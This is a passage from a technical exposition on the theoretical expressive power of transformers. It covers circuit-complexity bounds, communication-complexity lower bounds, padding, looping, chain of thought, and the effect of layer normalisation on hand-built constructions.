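The complete network normalises after every sublayer, which changes the numbers but not the pattern. In Chiang and Cholak's tests, the loss with a positive $\varepsilon$ was lower than without normalisation, but still approached 1 bit as the strings grew. The reason is that normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ is not Lipschitz: near the zero vector, an arbitrarily small change in $s$ can flip the output from one fixed value to its opposite. Any positive $\varepsilon$ makes it Lipschitz, and Hahn's theorem applies again. (Normalisation has other uses in constructions, which a later section covers.)

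### Why the theorem and the network agree

Hahn's theorem limits how far apart the outputs for "odd" and "even" can be, but does not require them to be equal. In the network without normalisation, they are $4\tanh(c)/n^2$ apart for even $n$, which is never zero and is well within the limit of $C/n$ for long strings. Accuracy depends only on the sign of $s$, while the loss also depends on its size. The network is therefore an exact classifier over the reals, even though its loss approaches that of a coin toss.

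Hahn proves that hard-attention transformers misclassify some strings, but explains that an equally strong result for softmax would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. The softmax theorem in the paper is therefore about loss rather than misclassification.

The small difference becomes a problem when PARITY is one step in a larger computation. Yang and colleagues point out in their simulation paper that a later layer usually needs a bit to be close to 0 or 1. A ramp that turns $s$ into such a bit needs a slope of order $n^2$, so fixed weights can do this only up to a maximum length.

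## Impossibility proofs for fixed depth, width and precision

Hahn's theorem limits how confident a softmax transformer can be, but the parity network shows that a transformer can give correct answers with low confidence. Theorists use two other methods to prove that every choice of weights gives a wrong answer on some input. One method shows that Boolean circuits with known limits can simulate every transformer of a certain kind, so those transformers can't compute anything the circuits can't. The other counts how many bits an attention layer can carry from one part of the input to another.

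### Simulation by circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. It has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. The following classes allow a number of gates that grows like some power of $n$:

| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC$^0$ | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant |
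| TC$^0$ | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most inputs are 1 | constant |
| NC$^1$ | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | proportional to $\log n$ |

Each class contains the one above it. TC$^0$ is strictly larger than AC$^0$, because no AC$^0$ family computes majority or parity. Nobody knows whether NC$^1$ is strictly larger than TC$^0$.

Transformers with unique-hard attention fall within AC$^0$, even if their numbers have unlimited precision. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved this in 2022 by showing that such a network has few possible vectors. Before the first layer, a vector depends only on a symbol and its position, so an alphabet of $a$ symbols allows at most $an$ vectors. A unique-hard head copies from a single position. With one head per layer, each new vector therefore depends on two old ones, and a layer at most squares the number of possibilities. After $L$ layers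 there are at most

$$(an)^{2^L}$$

of them. For fixed $L$ this is a power of $n$, so a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough to name any vector. An AC$^0$ circuit can store every function of so few bits as a table, and it can find the winning position by comparing all pairs of scores at once. The circuit may still be enormous: for bit strings of length 1,000 and two layers, the bound is $2000^4$, or $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ vectors. But its depth is constant, so no unique-hard transformer computes parity or majority at every length.

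Softmax and average-hard attention take averages of up to $n$ numbers, which majority gates can compute and AC$^0$ circuits cannot. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers of fixed depth fall within uniform TC$^0$ if every number has at most order $\log n$ bits. "Uniform" means that one simple algorithm can generate the circuits for all lengths. Theorists favour this *log precision* because it is just enough to store a position or the fraction $1/n$. Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* showed that the bound also holds for average-hard attention without rounding, and for softmax attention with a number of bits that grows like a power of $n$.

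With a fixed number of bits of precision, softmax and average-hard transformers can no longer compute functions outside AC$^0$, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey. An attention weight of $1/n$ rounds to zero once the string length $n$ is large enough, so a head can no longer average over the whole string. The parity network also fails on long strings, because its output shrinks as $1/n^2$ and eventually rounds to zero.

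### Permutations and formulas

Parity is in TC$^0$, so the softmax construction is consistent with the circuit bound. A related problem is probably outside TC$^0$. Each token is a rearrangement of five objects, and the network has to output the combined effect of the whole sequence. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is *complete* for NC$^1$, meaning that AC$^0$ circuits can translate every problem in NC$^1$ into it. It remains complete when the tokens are limited to the 60 rearrangements that consist of an even number of swaps, known as the group $A_5$.

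Barrington's proof makes permutations do logic. Let $x$ and $y$ be bits, let $a$ and $b$ be permutations, and let $a^0$ mean "leave everything in place". Consider the sequence

$$a^x\, b^y\, a^{-x}\, b^{-y}.$$

If either bit is 0, the permutations cancel and no object moves. If both are 1, objects move only if $a$ and $b$ do not commute. For the cycles $a = (1\,2\,3\,4\,5)$ and $b = (1\,3\,5\,4\,2)$, read from left to right, the result is the cycle $(1\,3\,2\,5\,4)$, so the four permutations compute an AND. A NOT needs only one more fixed permutation, which can merge with its neighbour. To evaluate a nested formula, we replace each permutation by the sequence for the corresponding subformula, so each level makes the sequence at most four times as long. A formula of depth $d$ therefore takes at most $4^d$ permutations, which is a power of $n$ if $d$ is proportional to $\log n$. The construction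 fails with only two objects, which is the case of parity, because all rearrangements of two objects commute.

If a log-precision transformer of fixed depth could compose these permutations at every length, TC$^0$ would equal NC$^1$. The same would follow if it could evaluate Boolean formulas such as (1 AND 0) OR (NOT 0), another NC$^1$-complete problem. Both impossibility results are therefore conditional on the two classes being different, as most researchers expect.

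The condition that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ still seems to be unproved at the end of 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open the question of whether TC$^0$ equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. P contains NC$^1$, so a proof that TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ would have answered that question too. In September, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) still treated the hardness of composing $A_5$ permutations as an assumption. AI systems have since solved many famous problems in complexity theory, but not this one, as far as the published lists show. As of 7 October, the theoretical results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) do not include a separation of the two classes. The November proof that VP differs from VNP concerns algebraic circuits, which build polynomials out of additions and multiplications, as the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

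Even a proof that the classes differ would show only that any given choice of weights fails at infinitely many lengths, possibly with long stretches of success in between. It would not identify a length at which transformers fail. *Ceiling of a Task* therefore makes the stronger assumption that every polynomial-size, constant-depth threshold circuit family fails at every sufficiently large length, and derives from it a limit on the share of random inputs that such circuits can get right. A sufficiently large network can still store all the answers for any single length.

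### Counting the bits that one layer can carry

Communication arguments need no unproved assumption, and they give an actual number for each length. Imagine that two people, Alice and Bob, each hold some of the input tokens and want to compute the output of a one-layer transformer at the last position. Both know all the weights and the last token. Each head computes

$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{s_j} v_j + \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{Alice}} e^{s_j} + \sum_{j \in \text{Bob}} e^{s_j}} .$$

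Alice can work out her own part of the numerator and of the denominator, because the scores depend only on her tokens and on the last one. If the values have $d_v$ coordinates, her part consists of $d_v + 1$ numbers. Suppose $p$ bits are enough for each of them. For $H$ heads she then sends

$$H(d_v + 1)\,p$$

bits, and Bob adds his own part and computes the rest of the network. If a task requires Alice to send at least $k$ bits, every one-layer transformer that solves it must satisfy $H(d_v+1)p \ge k$. The word embeddings, the position encoding and the feed-forward layer can be anything at all, since Alice and Bob compute them without communicating.

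The induction head is a good first case. Let Alice hold $k$ letters, each A or B, and let Bob hold a number $i$ between 1 and $k$. They form a string in which Bob puts C before Alice's $i$-th letter and A before each of her other letters, with another C at the end. For Alice's letters ABBA and $i = 3$, this gives AAABCBAAC. The earlier C is followed by B, Alice's third letter. An induction head outputs that B at the final C, so Bob can use it to learn any one of Alice's letters by choosing $i$.

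This is impossible if Alice sends fewer than $k$ bits. There are $2^k$ possible rows of letters, so two different rows would produce the same message. They differ in at least one place, and if Bob asks for that place, he gives the same answer for both rows and is wrong for one of them. Since the string has $n = 2k+1$ symbols, a one-layer transformer needs

$$H(d_v+1)\,p \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{2}.$$

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, by Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky (2024), gives an argument of this kind. For a layer with 32 heads, 128 coordinates per head and 16 bits per number, Alice's message has 66,048 bits, so the layer must fail on some string of 132,099 symbols. The two-layer construction given earlier needs only one head per layer, three coordinates per value and enough bits to store the square of a position. The required size grows in proportion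 to $n$ for one layer but like $\log n$ for two.

In 2023, the same three researchers had used communication complexity to show that matching triples is harder for attention than matching pairs. In the pair problem, the tokens are whole numbers, and each position must determine whether its number and another add up to a multiple of $M$. One head can do this with the query $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ and the key $(\cos\theta_j, -\sin\theta_j)$, where $\theta_j = 2\pi x_j/M$. The score is then $\cos(\theta_i + \theta_j)$, which reaches 1 only for a matching pair. A blank token with a score slightly below 1 receives the attention when there is no match.

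For triples, the task at position $i$ is to decide whether $x_i + x_j + x_\ell$ is a multiple of $M$ for some $j$ and $\ell$. This is an obstacle for attention because each score compares only two positions. Let Alice and Bob each hold a set of numbers between 1 and $k$, and let $M = 4k+4$. Alice writes the token $m$ for each number $m$ in her set, and Bob writes $-(k+1)-m$ for each $m$ in his. Both write 0 for the missing numbers, and the last token is $k+1$. The last token belongs to a matching triple exactly when some $m$ is in both sets. For $k = 3$ and the sets {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the tokens modulo 16 are 1, 0, 3, then 0, 10, 9, then 4. The number 3 is in both sets, and its tokens give the match 4 + 3 + 9 = 16.

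Bob can choose a set with a single member to find out whether Alice's set contains that member. Her message must again have at least $k$ bits, and one layer must grow in proportion to the number of tokens. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky used a more general theorem about disjoint sets and conjectured that triple matching stays hard for several layers.

Satwik Bhattamishra, Michael Hahn and colleagues proved in 2024 that one-layer transformers also need linear size to recognise Dyck languages (sets of balanced bracket strings) with more than one kind of bracket, even if the nesting depth is limited. The argument works without nesting. Alice writes $k$ opening brackets, each round or square, Bob writes a closing bracket after each one, and an end marker follows. For example, `()[]` is balanced but `()[)` is not. The network accepts exactly when Bob's choices match Alice's, so each possible row of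 opening brackets needs its own message, and Alice again needs $k$ bits. Two small layers can handle these strings. A previous-token head brings each pair together, and an averaging head collects the mismatches.

### Why several layers are harder to rule out

The two-party argument does not extend to a second layer. After one layer, the vector at every position may depend on both Alice's and Bob's tokens, so they would have to exchange partial sums for all $n$ positions. This is more information than the whole input contains, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

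In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu found a way around this for networks with a causal mask. In their task, the input lists $L$ functions as tables, and the network has to apply them one after another to a starting value. They proved that for any fixed $L$, a network with $L$ layers needs a width that grows like a power of $n$, while $L+1$ layers can do the task with exponentially smaller width. The proof divides the input among many parties and uses the fact that the causal mask stops vectors at early positions from depending on later tokens.

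This was the first such limit for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The exponent of $n$ gets very small as $L$ grows, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the required width grows, but much less useful for a model of realistic size. The theorem also doesn't extend to transformers without a mask. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, lower bounds for those would imply lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, where the standard techniques don't work.

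### Exact descriptions of what fixed precision allows

Some architectures are simple enough for theorists to identify the exact class of languages they recognise. Theorists give a construction for every language in the class and prove that the architecture can recognise no others.

Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell gave such a description in 2025 for transformers with fixed precision, a causal mask and no position encoding. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that both softmax and average-hard networks of this kind have the same expressive power as a small logic called PFO$^2$[<]. Its formulas can state that some earlier position has a property, and that property can itself refer to still earlier positions. For example, the logic can express "there is an earlier b, and before it an a" but not "the symbol directly before this one is a b".

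These networks can't check whether a string alternates, as in ababab. Once a statement of the form "some earlier position has this property" becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the string. A given network can test only finitely many such statements, so on a long alternating string their truth values eventually stop changing. From then on, the network can't distinguish one a from another. Inserting an extra a at that point makes no new statement true, so a network that accepts the alternating string also accepts the faulty one.

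Hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the rightmost position avoids this, because it can fetch the previous symbol. Masked unique-hard transformers without position encodings recognise exactly the *star-free* languages, those that first-order logic can define using the order of positions. These include the alternating strings but not parity.

A less severe kind of rounding leads to *C-RASP*, a small programming language whose basic operation is counting. One line of a C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that satisfy a condition, and another can compare such counts. The hand-set bracket checker described earlier can be written as a C-RASP program in which one line counts the brackets up to each position and a later line counts the violations. The second count depends on the first, so the program has depth 2, which matches the hand-set network's two attention layers. This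 match is an instance of a general result. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang proved that C-RASP is exactly as powerful as transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, and that translating between the two preserves depth.

They also proved that, for every depth, a deeper C-RASP program can recognise some language that no program of that depth can, however long the program is. Their example languages consist of strings of alternating blocks, such as a run of a's, then b's, then a's again. The theorem is unconditional and allows any fixed width, so in those respects it is stronger than the results on circuits and look-up chains. However, it applies only when one program must work at every length, and it covers only this rounding scheme. In experiments on tasks of this kind, the theory predicted how many layers trained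 transformers without position encodings needed to handle strings longer than those in training.

### Padding the input

All the limits above assume a fixed architecture, and relaxing that assumption could change them. The mildest relaxation is to append blank tokens to the input. These tokens carry no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute.

An ordinary attention layer compares about $n^2$ pairs of positions. A TC$^0$ circuit may have $n^3$ gates or more, so for a string of 1,000 symbols it could need a billion. With enough padding, a designer can assign each gate its own position and evaluate the circuit one level at a time. Svete and colleagues put the wiring into the position encoding. A position that has to find position $m$ carries the vector

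$$\left(\sqrt{1/m},\ \sqrt{1 - 1/m}\right).$$

These are all unit vectors, so the dot product of two of them is largest when they encode the same $m$. But the scores for neighbouring values differ from that maximum by only about $1/(8m^3)$, or $10^{-10}$ at $m = 1{,}000$, so the construction's precision must grow with the logarithm of the input length.

With a polynomial amount of padding, the upper bounds become exact. Transformers with fixed precision can then compute everything in AC$^0$, and those with log precision everything in TC$^0$, using either softmax or average-hard attention. In both cases, the weights may depend on the input length $n$ if an algorithm with logarithmic memory can produce them. Width times precision, the number of bits available at each position, must also grow at least as fast as $\log n$, because fewer bits could not distinguish $n$ positions. Svete and colleagues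 found that width beyond this requirement does not let the network compute more functions, and neither does precision beyond $\log n$. Extra width also cannot replace precision, since a network with fixed precision stays within AC$^0$ even if its width grows polynomially in $n$.

It is unclear whether softmax can do as well with the same weights at every length. Average-hard attention can, but softmax seems to need a temperature that depends on the length. Svete and colleagues also conjecture that unpadded transformers of modest size cannot compute some functions in AC$^0$ or TC$^0$, unless circuits with more gates are no more powerful. Even with padding, transformers stay within TC$^0$, so they cannot compose permutations of five objects if TC$^0$ and NC$^1$ differ.

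### Letting the depth grow

Extra layers do solve the permutation problem. Each position holds a one-hot code for one of the 60 permutations in $A_5$, and a start symbol at position 0 holds the identity permutation. In layer $t$, position $i$ uses a quadratic look-up to fetch the product stored at position $i - 2^{t-1}$, and the feed-forward layer multiplies it by the position's own product. For each pair of permutations $g$ and $h$, the feed-forward layer uses one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_g + v_h - 1)$, to detect the pair. Another 120 units clear the old codes.

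After layer $t$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^t$ permutations, or of all of them if there are fewer. (An address below 0 selects the start symbol, which is the nearest position.) Twenty layers with 123 coordinates and 3,720 hidden units can therefore compose 1,048,576 permutations exactly, assuming real-number arithmetic and hard attention. This is compatible with the impossibility result for fixed depth because the same network fails on longer sequences, though few applications would reach those lengths.

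A *looped* transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow without adding weights. Svete and colleagues determined what padded networks gain when the number of repetitions is proportional to $(\log n)^d$. The classes AC$^d$ and TC$^d$ in the following table resemble AC$^0$ and TC$^0$ but allow circuit depth proportional to $(\log n)^d$.

| Architecture | Fixed precision | Log precision |
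|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | within AC$^0$ | within TC$^0$ |
| Fixed depth, padding | exactly AC$^0$ | exactly TC$^0$ |
| Order $(\log n)^d$ loops, padding | exactly AC$^d$ | exactly TC$^d$ |
| Fixed depth, order $\log n$ written steps | within AC$^0$ | within TC$^0$ |

With $d = 1$, even a fixed-precision network can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, because each round can double the length of the paths it checks. The class AC$^1$ also contains NC$^1$, which includes the evaluation of Boolean formulas.

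### Writing intermediate steps

A language model can also lengthen its computation by writing tokens and reading them back, which is called *chain of thought*. The last row of the table shows that a few such steps do not raise the upper bound. If the model writes $c \log_2 n$ bits, there are only $n^c$ possible texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written, and output the answer that follows from it.

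Transformers can compute substantially more when they take a number of steps proportional to $n$. To compose permutations, for example, the model writes the running product after each one, so each step only multiplies two permutations. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, with linearly many steps, average-hard transformers with log precision can compute every linear-time function, and that every problem they recognise can be solved in at most quadratic time. With polynomially many steps, these transformers recognise exactly the problems in P.

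With no limit on the number of steps, transformers are *Turing-complete*: for every computer program, some choice of weights makes the transformer carry it out. The usual construction imitates a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each written token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer

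1. adds up all earlier moves to get the head's current position,
2. finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place, and
3. reads the symbol written at that step.

Suppose the machine writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The head is now back in the second cell. The machine last wrote there in its second step, so the symbol under the head is Y. If the head is visiting a cell for the first time, the transformer takes the symbol from the original input or treats the cell as blank.

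Step 1 uses an averaging head, which returns the sum of the moves divided by the number of steps. Because this divisor changes at each step, two visits to the same cell produce different numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal removed the divisor with layer normalisation, as the next section explains. Early proofs of Turing-completeness used hard attention and unlimited precision. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues have since proved it for softmax attention with log precision, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta.

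Turing-completeness is compatible with the limits on fixed depth, because each token the model writes adds another pass through all the layers. Turing-completeness also requires an unlimited context. A deployed model has a fixed context window and a fixed number format, so it can carry out only computations whose written record fits.

Loops can replace written steps if the memory grows as well. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies a looped transformer with hard attention that adds one blank position in every round. Its weights have fixed precision, but its activations are exact fractions. Such a network can compute every computable function that always halts, and Musat also determines how large its weights must be. If the shortest program for the function has $K$ bits, the minimum number of non-zero weights grows like

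$$\frac{K}{\log_2 K}.$$

A program of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights. Each weight's value can store only a few bits, but its position in the matrices stores about $\log_2 K$ more. Fewer weights cannot suffice for long programs, because a list of the non-zero weights and their positions would then be a shorter program for the same function. Other researchers have written out the weights of looped machines and run them, as a later section describes.

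## What layer normalisation does to a construction

Most of the constructions so far assume that each layer reads the residual stream as earlier layers left it. In a practical transformer, layer normalisation comes in between and changes nearly every number the designer has stored. The examples below use gain $\gamma = 1$, shift $\beta = 0$ and, except where stated, stabilising constant $\varepsilon = 0$.

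### Lost scale and a shared divisor

The vector (3, 1, −3, −1) has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, so it normalises to about (1.342, 0.447, −1.342, −0.447). Doubling the vector to (6, 2, −6, −2) also doubles the standard deviation, so the normalised result is the same. Adding 2 to every coordinate of the first vector, which gives (5, 3, −1, 1), doesn't change the result either. If the first coordinate holds a count, a layer that reads only the normalised vector gives the same output for the first two vectors, whose counts are 3 and 6, whatever its weights are. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it gives a different result for the third vector, but it still gives the same result for the first two.

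*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes this loss geometrically. Every normalised vector of $d$ coordinates has length $\sqrt d$ and is perpendicular to the vector of ones. For any direction $v$ perpendicular to the vector of ones, normalisation sends every vector $\alpha v + \beta(1, \dots, 1)$ with positive $\alpha$ to one point and every such vector with negative $\alpha$ to another.

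The divisor also depends on every coordinate, so circuits that share a residual stream disturb each other. Suppose one circuit stores a bit as (1, −1) and another stores a number $b$ next to it as $(b, -b)$. After normalisation, the first circuit finds

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+b^2)/2}}$$

where it had stored a 1. This is 1.41 for $b = 0$, 1 for $b = 1$ and 0.2 for $b = 7$. The ramp used earlier, which sends everything up to ¼ to 0, would turn the bit into a 0 in the last case. Parallel composition therefore fails even though neither circuit writes to the other's coordinates.

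Layer normalisation divides all coordinates at a position by the same number, so it preserves their ratios when their mean is zero. Keeping attention's output correct is harder because attention combines positions with different divisors. If two positions hold 1 and −1 and their divisors are 1 and 5, a head that averages them returns 0.4 instead of 0.

### Codes that survive normalisation

The first step is to fix the mean at zero by storing each vector $x$ together with $-x$, as in the parity network. This doubles the width of the residual stream, and the output matrices must write every result twice, with opposite signs. One spare coordinate that holds the negative of the sum of all the others would also fix the mean at zero.

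*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) shows that a related trick with the weights lets RMSNorm exactly replace a layer normalisation that directly follows a linear layer. Subtracting the mean of each column of the weight matrix from that column, and the mean of the bias from the bias, makes the linear layer's outputs sum to zero for every input. If the designer centres everything that writes to the residual stream in this way, the two kinds of normalisation give the same result.

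Fixing the mean is enough for the bracket checker described earlier. In its first attention layer, every vector contains a 1 or −1 and otherwise zeros, so the divisor is the same everywhere and the average is correct up to a known factor. The second attention layer averages numbers that are never negative, and the network only needs to test whether the result is positive, which unequal divisors cannot change. The checker therefore remains exact at every length. Chiang and Cholak's parity network also depends only on a sign.

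Other circuits need the actual values, so the designer has to fix the divisor too. A bit stored as (1, −1) or (−1, 1) always has a variance of 1, so a vector made entirely of such pairs passes through normalisation unchanged. One-hot codes also have a constant variance. For example, a vector of four one-hot blocks with three coordinates each always has a mean of ⅓ and a standard deviation of 0.471, so every 1 becomes 1.414 and every 0 becomes −0.707. The next layer's weights can compensate for this fixed change.

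Empty slots need some care, because filling one with a bit changes the variance. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) replaces each coordinate with four:

| Value | Code |
|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |

An empty slot now has the same mean and variance as a full one. To change a 0 into a 1, a layer adds (0, 2, −2, 0). The average of the first two coordinates returns the original value. (The paper's text says to average the new representation, but the average of all four coordinates is always 0.)

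These codes suit circuits whose values stay discrete after every sublayer, but not circuits that use an averaging head, which can return any fraction between 0 and 1, or softmax look-ups, whose leakage moves the coordinates slightly away from ±1. A unit-length code such as $(\sqrt{1/m}, \sqrt{1-1/m})$, used above for padded inputs, represents many different numbers as vectors of the same length. But the position encoding has to supply this code, because a ReLU layer can't compute square roots exactly.

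### Recovering a magnitude from a ratio

Another possibility is to store a constant next to the number. The vector $(x, 1, -x, -1)$ normalises to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2+1}}\;(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1).$$

For $x = 3$ the first two coordinates are 1.342 and 0.447, and for $x = 6$ they are 1.395 and 0.232. Their ratio is still $x$, but a ReLU layer cannot divide one by the other.

If $x$ takes only finitely many values, the layer doesn't have to divide. The first coordinate, $a$, always increases with $x$. For $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ it is 0, 1, 1.265 and 1.342, and a piecewise-linear function can pass through the four required points:

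$$f(a) = a + 2.775\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1) + 9.258\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-1.265).$$

Apart from rounding in the printed coefficients, this returns 0, 1, 2 and 3 exactly. The slopes grow like $x^3/\sqrt2$, though, and reach about 700 million near $x = 1{,}000$. Reading the second coordinate instead reduces the slope there to about 700,000. If other circuits share the vector, the layer has to handle every combination of their values, so the number of cases multiplies.

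No ReLU layer can do this for every $x$ in an interval. On some smaller interval, the layer's output would have to be a single linear function of the normalised coordinates, which means that

$$(\alpha x + \beta)\sqrt{\frac{2}{x^2+1}} + \delta = x$$

for some constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$. Moving $\delta$ to the right and squaring gives $2(\alpha x+\beta)^2 = (x-\delta)^2(x^2+1)$. The right side contains $x^4$ and the left side does not, so the equation holds for at most four values of $x$. (A later section discusses a similar theorem for gated layers with RMSNorm.)

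Comparisons don't require the magnitude. To test whether $x$ exceeds 5, the layer subtracts five times the normalised constant from the normalised $x$ and checks the sign. The designer can also replace every bias in a feed-forward layer with a weight on the constant coordinate, so that the layer computes the intended output divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$.

Replacing the 1 with a large constant $M$ approximately preserves $x$. Multiplying the normalised vector by $M/\sqrt2$ makes its first coordinate $xM/\sqrt{x^2+M^2}$, which is 9.9995 for $x = 10$ and $M = 1{,}000$. Akyürek and colleagues used the same idea to protect their regression operations from normalisation.

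### Pre-norm, post-norm and the final normalisation

In a post-norm transformer, the normalised vector replaces the old one. If the sum of a sublayer's input and output at some position is (3, 1, −3, −1) for one string and (6, 2, −6, −2) for another, normalisation produces the same vector for both, and the difference at that position is lost.

A pre-norm transformer keeps the original vector in the residual stream and normalises only the copy that the sublayer reads. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) makes this distinction: two states that look the same to the normalised branch can still differ as long as the residual stream remains beside it. A later layer can then make the difference visible. Suppose the residual stream has two more coordinates, both zero, and a feed-forward layer uses its bias to write 1 and −1 there. The next normalisation turns the two vectors into

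| Residual stream | Normalised first coordinate | Normalised constant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −3, −1, 1, −1) | 1.567 | 0.522 | 3 |
| (6, 2, −6, −2, 1, −1) | 1.623 | 0.270 | 6 |

Pre-norm causes a different problem for circuits that overwrite values. The method described earlier cancels the old value $x$ by adding $-x$, but a pre-norm layer can read only $x/\sigma$. Subtracting this leaves $x - x/\sigma$, unless $\sigma$ is a known constant that the weights can correct for. The outputs of a layer without biases are also divided by $\sigma$, while the constant in the residual stream is not. The designer can write the normalised constant next to the result so that later layers have a reference at the same scale. In post-norm, the sublayer's input and output have the same scale.

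A pre-norm network normalises once more after its last layer. If the mean is zero and the output layer has no bias, this divides every symbol's score by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring symbol stays the same. If the output layer has a bias, normalising can change which symbol scores highest. Suppose the residual stream gives two symbols scores of 3 and 1, and the biases add 0 and 1.5. Without the final normalisation, the first symbol scores higher, by 3 to 2.5. If the normalisation divides the original scores by 3, the second scores higher, by 1.83 to 1.

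Normalisation can change the output probabilities even without a bias. The copying head with $c = 2$ gave the two symbols scores of 0.711 and 0.289, so the correct symbol had a probability of 60 per cent. If the final vector contains only these scores and their negatives, normalisation raises the scores to 1.31 and 0.53, and the probability to 69 per cent. To raise it further, the designer has to enlarge the output weights, because the normalised vector has length $\sqrt d$ however large the values in the residual stream are.

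### The layer-norm hash

Normalisation breaks the quadratic look-up, because the keys contain $j$ and $j^2$ and the divisor grows with them. It also offers a replacement. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, introduced the *layer-norm hash*, which encodes a number $x$ as the normalised vector

$$\mathrm{lh}(x) = \mathrm{LN}(x, 1, -x, -1).$$

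The dot product of two such codes is

$$\mathrm{lh}(q)\cdot\mathrm{lh}(k) = \frac{4(qk+1)}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}} = 4\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $(q, 1)$ and $(k, 1)$. Different numbers give different directions, so the score reaches 4 only when $q = k$. For the address 3, the scores are as follows. The middle row assumes that each key position holds only $1$, $j$, $j^2$ and their negatives, and it leaves out a common factor from the query.

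| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic code without normalisation | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Quadratic code with normalised keys | 5 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Layer-norm hash | 3.578 | 3.960 | 4 | 3.988 |

The hash is most useful for counts, which averaging heads return divided by the position $i$. A count of 3 is stored as 0.3 at position 10, next to $1/i = 0.1$, and as 0.6 at position 5, next to $1/i = 0.2$. The vectors (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, −0.6, −0.2) have the same hash because they differ only in scale. The hash therefore removes the unwanted divisor through the same loss of scale that destroyed a count at the start of this section.

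Merrill and Sabharwal use this in the Turing machine simulation described in the previous section. The transformer finds earlier visits to a cell by comparing hashes of the machine's location. A second hash, of a quantity that decreases with the position, adds a small bonus for recent steps. The attention head also retrieves the location hash stored at the selected step. If it differs from the hash of the current location, the machine has never written in the current cell.

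Neighbouring addresses have very similar scores. The gap between $q$ and $q+1$ is about

$$\frac{2}{(q^2+q+1)^2},$$

which is 0.012 for $q = 3$ and $2 \times 10^{-12}$ for $q = 1{,}000$. Hard attention can still select the right position over the reals. Softmax would have to multiply the scores by about $4.5 \times 10^{12}$ to retrieve a bit to within ¼ among a thousand positions, compared with 9 for the quadratic code without normalisation. Numbers just below 4 in the usual 32-bit format are about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so neighbouring scores start to coincide at addresses of around 54.

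The hash also requires *selective normalisation*, which standard transformers don't have. Its four coordinates must be normalised separately from the other values that the residual stream usually contains. Suppose the matching position holds (3, 1, −3, −1) and an unrelated pair (10, −10), while another position holds (4, 1, −4, −1) and two zeros. After ordinary normalisation over all six values, the query (3, 1, −3, −1) gives the match a score of 3.3 and the wrong position a score of 10.9.

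Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume *projected pre-norm*, in which each sublayer computes $F(\mathrm{LN}(Mx))$ and the matrix $M$ can remove unwanted coordinates before normalisation. The usual gain $\gamma$ cannot do this because it is applied after normalisation. According to the acknowledgements, David Chiang pointed out that an earlier version of the paper did not match standard pre-norm. He also showed that $k+1$ layers with one projected normalisation each can simulate a layer that normalises $k$ projections separately. Constructions with the hash are thus exact for a modified architecture with hard attention, but they do not automatically carry over to the weights of an existing model.

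### Keys that no query can select

The hash works because it gives all keys the same length. Without that, some keys may never get the highest score. If the keys are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a query $v$ gives them scores of $v$, $2v$ and $3v$. The key 3 scores highest when $v$ is positive, the key 1 scores highest when $v$ is negative, and the key 2 never scores higher than both. The same holds in any dimension for a key that is a weighted average of other keys. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it cannot be higher than all of them.

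Brody and colleagues point out that normalisation lets every key get the highest score for some query, unless another key has normalised to the same point. Normalised keys have equal length, so they lie on a sphere and none of them lies between the others. A query in the direction of one key therefore gives that key the highest score. The quadratic code does something similar without normalisation by placing its keys on a parabola.

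Removing the division by the standard deviation from a four-layer language model with vectors of only eight coordinates left between 32 and 51 per cent of the keys in each layer unselectable, compared with none when the division was kept. The model without the division also had a higher loss.

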